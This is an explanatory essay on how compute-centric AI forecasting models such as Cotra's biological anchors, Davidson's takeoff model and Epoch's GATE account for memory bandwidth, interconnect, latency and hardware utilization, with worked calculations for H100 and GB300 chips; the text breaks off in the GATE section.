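# How compute-centric takeoff models treat memory bandwidth and interconnect

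## What arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect each limit

Compute-centric models of AI progress forecast AI capabilities from the number of arithmetic operations that developers can afford. The best known is probably biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI could transform the economy. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing some human work to doing all of it. GATE, a later economic model from the research group Epoch AI, and the compute forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario also start from quantities of computation. The common unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for numbers that need not be whole. These models usually represent hardware by a single figure, FLOP/$, the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys.

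A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and it does no operations while it waits. A forecast that counts operations therefore relies on the assumption, stated or not, that data movement will speed up along with arithmetic. How much this assumption matters depends on the work the chip is doing.

### The bound

Arithmetic speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Datasheets give peak FLOP/s, the most a chip can do when it never waits for data. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many chips, and the links between those chips are the interconnect. Each link has a bandwidth, also measured in bytes per second, and a latency, which is the delay before even the shortest message arrives.

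What connects these rates is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a workload does for each byte it moves. If a workload does ten operations per byte and the memory delivers a trillion bytes per second, the chip cannot exceed ten trillion operations per second, whatever its datasheet promises. The same reasoning applies to bytes that travel between chips, which gives

$$\text{usable FLOP/s} = \min\left(P,\;\; B_{\text{mem}} \times I_{\text{mem}},\;\; B_{\text{net}} \times I_{\text{net}}\right)$$

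where $P$ is peak FLOP/s, $B_{\text{mem}}$ and $B_{\text{net}}$ are the bandwidths of memory and interconnect, $I_{\text{mem}}$ is operations per byte read from memory, and $I_{\text{net}}$ is operations per byte sent to other chips. Utilization is usable FLOP/s divided by $P$.

The first two terms make up what computer architects call the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses to compare every major type of AI chip. The formula takes a minimum because a chip can calculate, read and send at the same time, so the slowest activity limits the overall speed. Real software overlaps these activities imperfectly, so the formula gives an upper limit on speed.

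Dividing peak speed by bandwidth gives the intensity a workload needs to use the chip's full arithmetic speed. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls this ratio the machine balance and calculates it as 20 operations per byte for an ordinary processor with $10^{12}$ FLOP/s and 50 billion bytes per second of bandwidth. On that processor, a workload below 20 is memory-bound and would not run faster with faster arithmetic, while one above 20 is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

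### An H100 writing text

Forecasters now count AI hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak arithmetic speed as one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s on ordinary ("dense") data. Nvidia lists twice that, $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which assumes a pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half the work. The H100's memory delivers $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second, so the chip must do about 295 operations per byte to reach its dense peak.

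Text generation for a single user falls far short of that. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads all the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 1. At that intensity, the H100 can do $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 16 GB of parameters, would generate about 210 tokens per second on an H100, and the same number on a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth.

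The remedy is to serve many users together. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everybody's next token. A set of study notes, *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), gives the general expression for a batch of $B$ tokens passing through a layer with $D$ inputs and $F$ outputs, in 16-bit numbers:

$$I_{\text{mem}} = \frac{2BDF}{2BD + 2DF + 2BF} \approx B \quad \text{when } B \text{ is much smaller than } D \text{ and } F$$

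Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations divided by the bytes of the inputs, parameters and outputs. The parameters account for most of those bytes, so intensity is roughly the number of tokens in the batch. An H100 needs a batch of about 300 tokens to reach its peak speed on this part of the work. For most of Google's TPU chips, the threshold is 240, according to the notes.

Figures for an older chip, Nvidia's A100, fit this arithmetic well. Its 312 trillion FLOP/s and 1,935 GB/s imply a threshold of about 160. *PAPI* (2025) plots a 30-billion-parameter model on this chip, using a setup that guesses eight tokens ahead for each user and checks the guesses in one pass. With a batch of 16 users, 128 tokens go through each layer and the parameter layers are still memory-bound. They become compute-bound at around 32 users, when 256 tokens go through.

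Batching works poorly for attention, the step in which a model uses all the earlier tokens of a conversation. The chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and it rereads the whole cache for every new token. Users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, attention therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size, and the amount of data read grows with the length of the text.

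By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache of Llama 3 8B takes up 0.54 GB per user at about 4,000 tokens of context and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is more than the model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. With 100 users at 4,000 tokens, it would read about 70 GB per step (16 of parameters and 54 of caches) and do about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ operations with the parameters. That is 23 operations per byte, enough for 8% of peak arithmetic speed. This is still low, but more than twenty times the figure for one user. With 300 users at 500 tokens each, the same calculation gives about 45%. At 128,000 tokens, only three users' caches fit in memory alongside the model.

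Larger models have similar arithmetic intensities. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of theoretical limits from Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate intensities of 42 for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3 with 32 users. The chip they assume, based on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needs about 560 to reach peak speed at the 8-bit precision they use. Batching is therefore a large improvement over single-user generation in relative terms, but how close it gets to peak speed depends on the length of the conversations.

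### The same ratios for a GB300

The GB300 is a useful second case because there are so many of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.5 million in the world at the end of 2025. Nvidia sells the chip in racks of 72 and lists 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth per rack, or 8 TB/s per chip. The cloud provider Verda lists $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ dense 16-bit FLOP/s per chip.

| | H100 | GB300 |
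|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, dense 16-bit | $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes/s | $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ | $8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Operations needed per byte read | about 295 | about 310 |
| Fast links to nearby chips, bytes/s each way | $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $9 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Operations needed per byte sent | about 2,200 | about 2,800 |

A GB300 has 2.5 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and twice the bandwidth on its fast links to other chips. A forecaster who counts one GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents therefore gets the arithmetic right but overstates memory bandwidth slightly and link bandwidth by a quarter.

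The break-even batch size can also depend on the number format. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the precision of the numbers doubles a chip's throughput. It also halves the bytes per parameter, so the batch size needed to keep the chip busy should stay the same. This holds for the GB300 at 8 bits, but Nvidia gave the chip extra arithmetic throughput at 4 bits ($1.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s dense), which raises the break-even batch from about 310 tokens to about 470. Whether bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic from one chip to another can therefore depend on which number format is compared.

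### Prompts, training and the links between chips

Running a trained model, called inference, involves processing the prompt and then generating tokens. The prompt's tokens are all available at once, so a 2,000-token prompt puts 2,000 tokens through each layer for one reading of the parameters. That is far more than the 300 or so that either chip needs to be compute-bound. Prompt processing is therefore compute-bound even for one user, and peak FLOP/s is a decent guide to its speed. Generation produces each user's tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Operators plan their hardware around this difference. According to Davies and colleagues, DeepSeek sets aside ten times as many machines for generation as for prompts.

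Training resembles prompt processing in that the text already exists, so the chips can work on many tokens in parallel, and memory bandwidth is seldom the main limit on the large matrix multiplications. But a big training run uses thousands of chips. After each step, they have to exchange the corrections they have computed, and where a single layer is split between chips, they also exchange partial results during the step. Interconnect, the third term of the formula, can therefore limit training speed.

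The study notes work through the smallest case, one layer split across two chips. Each chip does half the work, $BDF$ operations, then sends its partial sums to the other, which takes $2BF$ bytes. The intensity is $BDF / 2BF = D/2$ operations per byte sent. The batch size $B$ cancels out because a larger batch increases the arithmetic and the data sent in the same proportion. Increasing the batch size therefore eases the memory bandwidth limit but not this one, and only a wider layer (a larger $D$) helps. On H100s, with a threshold of 2,200, the layer needs more than about 4,400 inputs before the links stop being the limit. Splitting the layer across more chips lowers the intensity, since each chip does less arithmetic while the partial sums stay the same size.

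Links between racks are slower still. A GB300 can send 900 GB/s within its rack but only 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, to other racks. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to do 25,000 operations for each byte it sends out of the rack. Engineers arrange training so that the heaviest communication stays among neighbouring chips and only the per-step corrections go further. That works as long as each chip has enough arithmetic to do between exchanges. If a developer doubles the number of chips and keeps the batch the same size, each chip does half as much arithmetic per step but sends about as much data as before. At some point communication takes longer than computation, which the textbook *How to Scale Your Model* calls being "communication bound", and further chips add little speed. Google's tuning guide for its recent Ironwood chip, MaxText's *Customizing model configs for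 TPUs*, warns that communication bandwidth can easily become the limit because the chip's arithmetic is so fast.

### Latency

None of the three terms covers delay. When many chips share a layer, they must combine their results before the next layer can start, and for very short messages the wait has almost nothing to do with bandwidth. Davies and colleagues therefore add it on at the end:

$$\text{time per token} = \max(\text{time to compute},\; \text{time to read memory}) + \text{exposed latency}$$

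Davies and colleagues assume three synchronizations per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, that comes to 0.57 milliseconds per token. Reading its 405 GB of 8-bit parameters with 128 chips at 4 TB/s each takes another 0.79 milliseconds. Together these times allow about 740 tokens per second for one user, close to the 776 that their full model gives. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth cuts the reading time to 0.2 milliseconds but leaves synchronization at 0.57, so speed rises to about 1,300 tokens per second, which is less than double. Even with infinite bandwidth, it would reach only about 1,760. Davies and colleagues conclude that synchronization has to take around a microsecond or the extra bandwidth is wasted.

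Epoch AI reached a compatible result with its own model of inference economics, in which the speed of serving a standard model grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Latency inside the chip also matters. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory latency has not improved, while bandwidth increases two- or threefold per generation.

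Latency mostly limits how fast one copy of a model can run. It limits the total number of tokens much less, because chips can often work on other users' requests while one request waits. Latency therefore matters more to a forecast that depends on AI researchers working at many times human speed than to one that depends only on their number. In training, steps have to follow one another, so latency eventually limits the size of a run.

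### Where this enters a compute-centric model

Compute-centric models differ a good deal in their details, but most share one skeleton:

$$\text{spending} \times \text{FLOP/\$} \times \text{software} = \text{effective compute} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{capability}$$

Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, relative to a base year. For example, Coefficient Giving, the funder for which Davidson wrote his report, explains that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. How much effective compute a given level of ability takes is a separate assumption. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of essays, states explicitly that hardware enters such forecasts through one metric, FLOP/s per dollar, which is multiplied by spending and algorithmic efficiency.

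Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a feedback loop in which more effective compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and automation brings in more investment and speeds up work on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute again. He measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction as about three years. The effective FLOP gap between these two AIs is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second than the first. Modellers usually state such factors in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. They also have to track runtime compute, the compute available to run copies of trained systems, because an AI contributes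 nothing until someone runs it.

The FLOP/$ term should account for utilization. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI. If it ran at peak for four years, it would do about $3.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per dollar of purchase price. At 40% utilization, it would do $1.5 \times 10^{18}$. If it only generated text for one user at a time, it would do about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$, more than two orders of magnitude below the peak figure. A single FLOP/$ value for both training and runtime compute can therefore be badly wrong for one even if it is right for the other.

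Bandwidth "keeps pace" if utilization stays constant as peak FLOP/s grows. Dividing the earlier formula by $P$ gives the condition for this.

$$\text{utilization} = \min\left(1,\;\; \frac{B_{\text{mem}}}{P}\, I_{\text{mem}},\;\; \frac{B_{\text{net}}}{P}\, I_{\text{net}}\right)$$

Bandwidth can grow as fast as arithmetic speed, or it can grow more slowly while engineers compensate by raising arithmetic intensity, using larger batches or models that move less data. Patel and Singh describe a series of attention designs made for this purpose. The latest, from DeepSeek, shrinks the key-value cache by roughly a factor of ten. A modeller has to count such a gain as either software or utilization, but not both.

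A constant shortfall from peak compute does little harm to a forecast. If chips always achieve 40% of peak, usable compute is about 0.4 orders of magnitude below peak every year, but its growth rate is unchanged, so a modeller can correct for the shortfall by multiplying peak compute by 0.4. If the modeller gets this factor wrong, the forecast dates shift by the time effective compute takes to grow by the size of the error. The time between two milestones hardly changes, because both dates shift by similar amounts.

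A growing shortfall changes the growth rate itself, so no fixed factor can correct for it. Epoch AI finds that peak performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. If, purely for illustration, bandwidth per dollar doubled only every five years and intensity stayed the same, then after ten years a dollar would buy 16 times the peak arithmetic but only four times the bandwidth, and a memory-bound workload would run only four times faster. Relative to the start, the right correction would be one half in year five and one quarter in year ten.

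Lagging bandwidth might not reduce utilization for years. Under the same invented rates, the number of operations per byte that a chip needs doubles every five years. If a chip needs 300 today and a training workload does 1,200, utilization would hold steady for ten years and then start to fall. In token generation, which is already memory-bound, it would fall from the first year. A long record of steady utilization in training therefore doesn't prove that bandwidth has kept up, because the workload may have started well above the chip's requirement.

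The shortfall could plausibly grow, because designers can raise peak speed by adding arithmetic units, while bandwidth is harder to increase. Course notes from the University of Washington describe this problem, known as the memory wall. Recent evidence is more mixed. The H100 and GB300 have almost the same 16-bit ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, and on a measure that Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The shortfall can shrink as well as grow, and a model with a fixed utilization rate captures neither change.

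## Biological anchors: one price per operation and a fixed utilization rate

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody had trained anything close, so she used the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, to estimate how many operations the training would need, then worked out when a developer could pay for them. Her median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it up to 2040.

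### From the brain to a training run

The method starts from an estimate of how fast the brain computes. In a 2020 report for Coefficient Giving, Joe Carlsmith gave a best-guess median of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and Cotra used the same central figure. She then multiplied it by ten because AI software in 2020 was probably less efficient than the brain. This adjustment is a judgment call, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah lists some of the considerations behind it in a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Human-made machines tend to use 100 to 1,000 times more energy than their biological equivalents, but a useful model can do without many skills that our ancestors needed.

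The result is $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second.

Next comes the size of the model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reasoned that a neural network typically does between 1 and 100 operations with each parameter every time it runs, and that a transformative model would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. That allows anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ parameters. She settled on a median of $3 \times 10^{14}$, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The training requirement then follows from one formula:

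$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is FLOP per subjective second and $P$ is the number of parameters. Training a model of that size takes $K P^{\alpha}$ data points, with $K$ and $\alpha$ fitted to earlier AI systems. Cotra's median for $\alpha$ is 0.8, and a model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters needs about $10^{13}$ data points. The effective horizon, $H$, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback within about a second, while learning to do scientific research might take months or years per data point.

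With a horizon of one second, the formula gives $10^{16} \times 1 \times 10^{13} = 10^{29}$ FLOP. Cotra used whole probability distributions instead of medians, and her estimates come out about ten times higher. She considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) and named the horizon length as her biggest uncertainty.

She also used anchors that skip some of these steps. One uses all the computation a brain does while growing up, another uses all the computation that nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, and a third sets the model's parameter count to just the number of bytes in the human genome. The medians below come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, and the weights from Cotra's comments in the discussion of her draft.

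| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough.

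### From a training run to a year

A developer can afford as many operations as its budget multiplied by FLOP/\$. Cotra assumed in 2020 that the largest training run would cost \$1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. A dollar would buy $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations in 2025, and this number would double every 2.5 years before levelling off around six orders of magnitude above its starting point. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.

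A rough calculation for the short-horizon network starts with the $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that \$1 billion buys in 2025. The required $10^{32}$ FLOP is about 18 doublings away. Rising spending contributes 0.5 doublings per year, and falling prices contribute 0.4. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, they contribute another 0.4. At 1.3 doublings per year, the training run becomes affordable in 14 years, around 2039, at a cost of about \$120 billion. Cotra's full model repeats this calculation for every anchor, lets the growth rates slow down, and weights the results. Its median date for affordability was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

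### The price of an operation

Cotra includes utilization in her estimate of FLOP per dollar. Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which rented for about \$1 an hour and had a peak of roughly $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. At peak speed, an hour's rent buys $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Cotra assumed that a training run would achieve about a third of peak, which reduces the figure to $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per dollar. Two doublings between 2020 and 2025 bring that to $4.8 \times 10^{17}$, close to the figure in her spreadsheet.

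Cotra chose one third because it was "in line with what people were achieving then", according to a 2022 explanation that Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. By 2022 she thought developers were reaching perhaps 50%. Her explanation doesn't tie the number to memory bandwidth or to the links between chips, so it can't be used to predict whether utilization should rise or fall as chips change.

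The 2022 revision shows that the level of utilization has little effect on the date. Cotra raised her 2025 figure from $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations per dollar, a factor of 9.5. She gave three reasons: the A100 was two to three times better value than the V100, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and utilization had risen by half. Taking the middle of each range, these multiply to about 9.4. The factor of 1.5 from utilization is 0.6 of a doubling, which moves the date by about five months at 1.3 doublings per year.

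Other inputs had larger errors. John Crox found in his 2025 report card that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute as a whole, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

An error in the 2.5-year doubling time, by contrast, compounds. Cotra chose 2.5 years as a compromise. Prices had recently fallen more slowly, but they had fallen faster over the longer record, and the A100 suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. She considered her hardware forecasts the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had interviewed no hardware experts for them.

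Cotra's discussion of prices treats communication as a cost. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, communication accounts for 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. Cotra suggested that chips with more localized memory could bring the cost of communication closer to that of arithmetic, reducing the total by a factor of about three. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could add a factor of two, for a sixfold gain from designing chips for deep learning. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* lists this gain with cheaper transistors and several economies of scale, and the full list multiplies to roughly 144-fold over 20 years.

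Whether the threefold gain is real depends on where the saving comes from. If arithmetic makes up only 20–30% of a chip's cost, cutting the total to a third means spending 6 to 21 times less on communication. New designs might make moving each byte that much cheaper, which would preserve bandwidth and utilization and make the gain real. But designers could also just provide less bandwidth. A chip would then need 6 to 21 times as many operations per byte to stay fully used, and any workload with too little arithmetic per byte would slow down. A forecast with a fixed utilization rate includes the saving in both cases but leaves out this slowdown.

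Nvidia has moved only slightly in that second direction. The requirement nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, then hardly changed with the GB300.

This part of the price forecast also helps explain a disagreement about dates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, estimated several of Cotra's inputs. Their answers implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar attributes the near-term part of the difference from Cotra's forecast to improvements specific to machine learning, including more arithmetic per unit of communication, which Cotra counted and the tournament's question left out. With the superforecasters' inputs for prices, spending and algorithms, the median in Cotra's model moves to about 2090. That shift is much larger than the five months from a better utilization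 rate, though spending accounts for more of it than prices do.

### What a brain's FLOP/s leaves out

The brain also moves data, since each neuron sends signals to thousands of others. It stores what it has learned in the same synapses where it uses that information, so it has no separate memory to read from. A count of operations per second doesn't measure how hard it would be to match this on a machine that keeps its parameters in memory chips, apart from its arithmetic units.

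Carlsmith discusses a "communication method", which would estimate the brain's computing power from how much information its parts exchange. He doesn't use it for his $10^{15}$ median, which rests mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method, an estimate of the operations needed to reproduce what neurons and synapses do. He also cautions that $10^{15}$ is the requirement for one type of brain model, not a figure uniquely "equivalent" to the brain.

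A single price per operation can leave out the cost of memory capacity and bandwidth, as Cotra's medians show. A model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters at two bytes each takes up 600 terabytes. Running one copy at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s takes the arithmetic capacity of about ten H100s, but reading all the parameters once per second takes the memory bandwidth of about 180, and storing them takes the memory of 7,500. At the chip's release price, 7,500 H100s would have cost about \$255 million, compared with \$340,000 for ten.

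Those 7,500 chips have enough arithmetic for about 740 copies, so if several hundred copies run at once and share the parameters, the number of chips per copy falls back towards ten. This doesn't change Cotra's date, which depends on the cost of training, not of running copies. It would matter a great deal to anyone using her $10^{16}$ to estimate how many AI workers a given stock of chips could support.

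The forecasting group AI Impacts instead tried a measure of communication, traversed edges per second (TEPS). It comes from Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark in which a machine searches a very large network of points and connections. The score is the number of connections the machine follows each second. The search involves little arithmetic, so the score depends largely on the speed of memory and of the links between processors.

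To estimate the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS), AI Impacts treated each synapse as an edge and each signal that crosses it as one traversal. Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gave $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS. The inputs Cotra cites, $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses that each fire 0.1 to 2 times per second, give a wider range of $10^{13}$ to $2 \times 10^{15}$ TEPS.

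TEPS and FLOP/s are different units, so the figure can't replace $10^{15}$ directly. AI Impacts converted it using supercomputers with scores in both units, which averaged about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. On that basis, a supercomputer that matched the brain's communication would have about $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, which is 1 to 2.5 orders of magnitude more than Carlsmith's median.

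The effect on Cotra's training requirement would be even larger. Her parameter count rises in proportion to $F$, so training FLOP grows as $F^{1.8}$, which would raise the requirement by roughly 1.8 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. At the growth rates in the rough calculation above, that would delay the date by about five to twelve years.

This is probably too pessimistic. Graph500 accesses memory in an unpredictable order, which computers do badly, while a neural network reads its parameters in a fixed order and can use each one for many tokens at once. Cotra's median model also already matches the brain in connections. Its $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters run 0.1 to 10 times per second, so it uses between $3 \times 10^{13}$ and $3 \times 10^{15}$ parameters per second, about the number of synaptic signals per second in the brain. The extra FLOP/s in the TEPS conversion mostly reflect how poorly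 supercomputers handle irregular searches, which AI developers don't need to run unless brain-like wiring turns out to be essential.

Asya Bergal, who commented on the draft report, preferred to keep the median and widen the uncertainty. She suggested a standard deviation of three to five orders of magnitude for the relation between the brain and a typical neural network of 2020, because the brain is much more interconnected.

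### Heim's objection

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* examined Cotra's hardware assumptions in 2021 and argued that FLOP/\$ measures only a computer's logic, leaving out its memory and interconnect. Heim wanted separate metrics, with operations per second for logic, capacity and response time for memory, and bandwidth for interconnect. Ten GPUs with 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion together, because some of the time goes to communication. An A100 could exchange 600 GB/s with its neighbours over Nvidia's own links but only 64 GB/s over a standard connection, so two clusters with identical peak FLOP/s might perform very differently.

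Heim also described a "processing overhang", meaning that chips could already do arithmetic faster than their memory and links could supply data. If so, better bandwidth alone would produce more usable computation, and a forecast based on FLOP/\$ would miss that improvement. Similarly, one team in the forecasting tournament suggested that FLOP/s might stop growing while memory designs kept improving, and that an "effective FLOP rate" might replace FLOP/s as the standard measure.

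The natural defense of Cotra's model is that utilization already accounts for slow memory and slow links, because both lower it. For a single run, this is true by definition. Heim largely accepted this defense in practice. After listing the problems with FLOP/s, *Transformative AI and Compute* recommends adjusting hardware performance by utilization and watching memory bandwidth more closely. It also points to MLPerf, a set of benchmarks in which hardware makers publish how long their systems take to train standard models. These times include any waiting for data, so a trend in them needs no separate correction.

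The definition can't justify assuming a utilization rate of one third for every year from 2025 to 2100, but that assumption can be tested against the record.

### Utilization in large training runs

Developers of several large models have published either their utilization or enough detail to calculate it. Google's 2022 PaLM paper gives comparable figures for PaLM and two earlier models. Meta published a range for Llama 3 405B in 2024. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from DeepSeek's own report of 37 billion parameters active per token, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours, which gives about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s per chip.

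| Training run | Year | Share of peak 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 21% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 33% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 35% |

Cotra's utilization estimate of one third was reasonable for 2020, if slightly high, and her later estimate of 50% was slightly too high. Utilization roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM as engineers learned to divide models among chips, and has since stayed around 40% or a little below. All five figures are within a factor of 1.6 of one third, and an error of that size moves Cotra's forecast date by about six months.

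This evidence therefore supports the defense, and more strongly than Heim's objection would suggest. Llama 3 still ran at about 40% utilization on H100s, even though that chip needs more operations per byte. Meta's figures also include a small test of interconnect, in which doubling the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, with the same number of tokens per step, lowered utilization only from 43% to 41%.

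Even a single chip can run well below its peak speed. Marius Hobbhahn measured utilization on one older Nvidia P100, where communication between chips could not slow the work, and most models reached between 30% and 75%. Two were below 4%, which he attributed mainly to software that miscounted their operations. Some of the shortfall in large runs may therefore have little to do with interconnect, and published percentages depend partly on how the developer counts operations.

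Number format is a more serious problem for the fixed rate. DeepSeek did most of its training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, so its 35% of the 16-bit peak is only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Cotra expected 8-bit arithmetic to double the operations per dollar, but in this run the usable speed per chip was no higher than Meta's with 16-bit numbers. Communication is probably part of the reason. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for export to China, and its model sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks on different chips, which adds traffic. One run isn't enough to establish how much of the 8-bit gain developers usually get, but anyone who combines 8-bit peaks with utilization rates from 16-bit runs could be off by a factor of two.

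This already affects estimates for current models, because leading developers now rarely publish utilization and outsiders have to assume it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum page, estimates that a frontier training run uses $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, assuming 200,000 H100s run for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak. At DeepSeek's 17%, the same chips would do about $5.5 \times 10^{26}$. The 40% may well be right for a company with better links and two more years of practice, but it is an assumption carried over from 16-bit training.

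The size of the projected training runs is another reason to be cautious about the fixed utilization rate. Llama 3 405B took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. In the rough calculation for the short-horizon anchor, the 2039 run takes about $2 \times 10^{30}$ physical operations, roughly 50,000 times as many, even after algorithmic progress has reduced the requirement. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that latency would cap runs on modern GPU setups at between $3 \times 10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP, so Cotra's model applies its fixed rate close to the point where utilization could start to fall steeply.

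## Epoch's GATE: compute in an economic growth model

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025, how fast spending grows and how fast prices fall both depend on how much people choose to invest. Cotra assumed both rates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE still bases the amount of compute needed for full automation on biological anchors, as Davidson's takeoff model does.

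In GATE, a "social planner" runs the world economy for the benefit of an average household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The chips train AI systems and run them as "digital workers", whose work raises output, leaving more to invest.

### From dollars to chips

GATE measures the world's stock of AI chips, $Q$, in operations per year. In Epoch AI's documentation, the stock changes according to

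$$\dot{Q} = I_q H - \delta_Q Q$$

where $I_q$ is the value of new chips at list price, $H$ is hardware efficiency (the operations per year that a dollar of chips can do), and $\delta_Q$ is the share of chips that wears out each year. The default for $\delta_Q$ is 30%, based on GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average.

Hardware efficiency starts at $10^{18}$ operations per year per dollar. Epoch divided the H100's peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s by a price of about \$40,000, which gives $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations per year per dollar, and rounded up. Using the peak speed means GATE in effect assumes 100% utilization for every chip the planner buys. At the 40% that large training runs typically achieve, the figure would be about $3 \times 10^{17}$.

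Fast expansion costs extra. To get chips with a list price of $I_q$, the planner has to spend

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a_Q H}\left(\left(\frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q} + 1\right)^{\chi} - 1\right)$$

with $\chi = 4$ and $a_Q = 2$ years. Adding half of the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the list price, and doubling the stock (before wear) costs ten times. Epoch chose two years because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and made the costs steep because the supply chain is hard to expand.

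The default starting stock for running AI is $10^{28}$ operations per year. Epoch began with estimates of $10^{29}$ and $3 \times 10^{29}$, based on chip sales and datasheet speeds, and reduced them because developers could not realistically put all of this capacity into AI. This reduction is the closest GATE comes to a utilization rate, but it applies only to existing chips. At GATE's price, the starting stock would cost \$10 billion, while default spending on new chips is \$200 billion a year. If a simulation starts from that stock, the adjustment cost formula turns the \$200 billion into only \$13 billion worth of chips. Applying the same tenfold reduction to new chips would raise this to \$52 billion.

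### Hardware research and its limit

Spending on hardware research, $I_H$, raises hardware efficiency:

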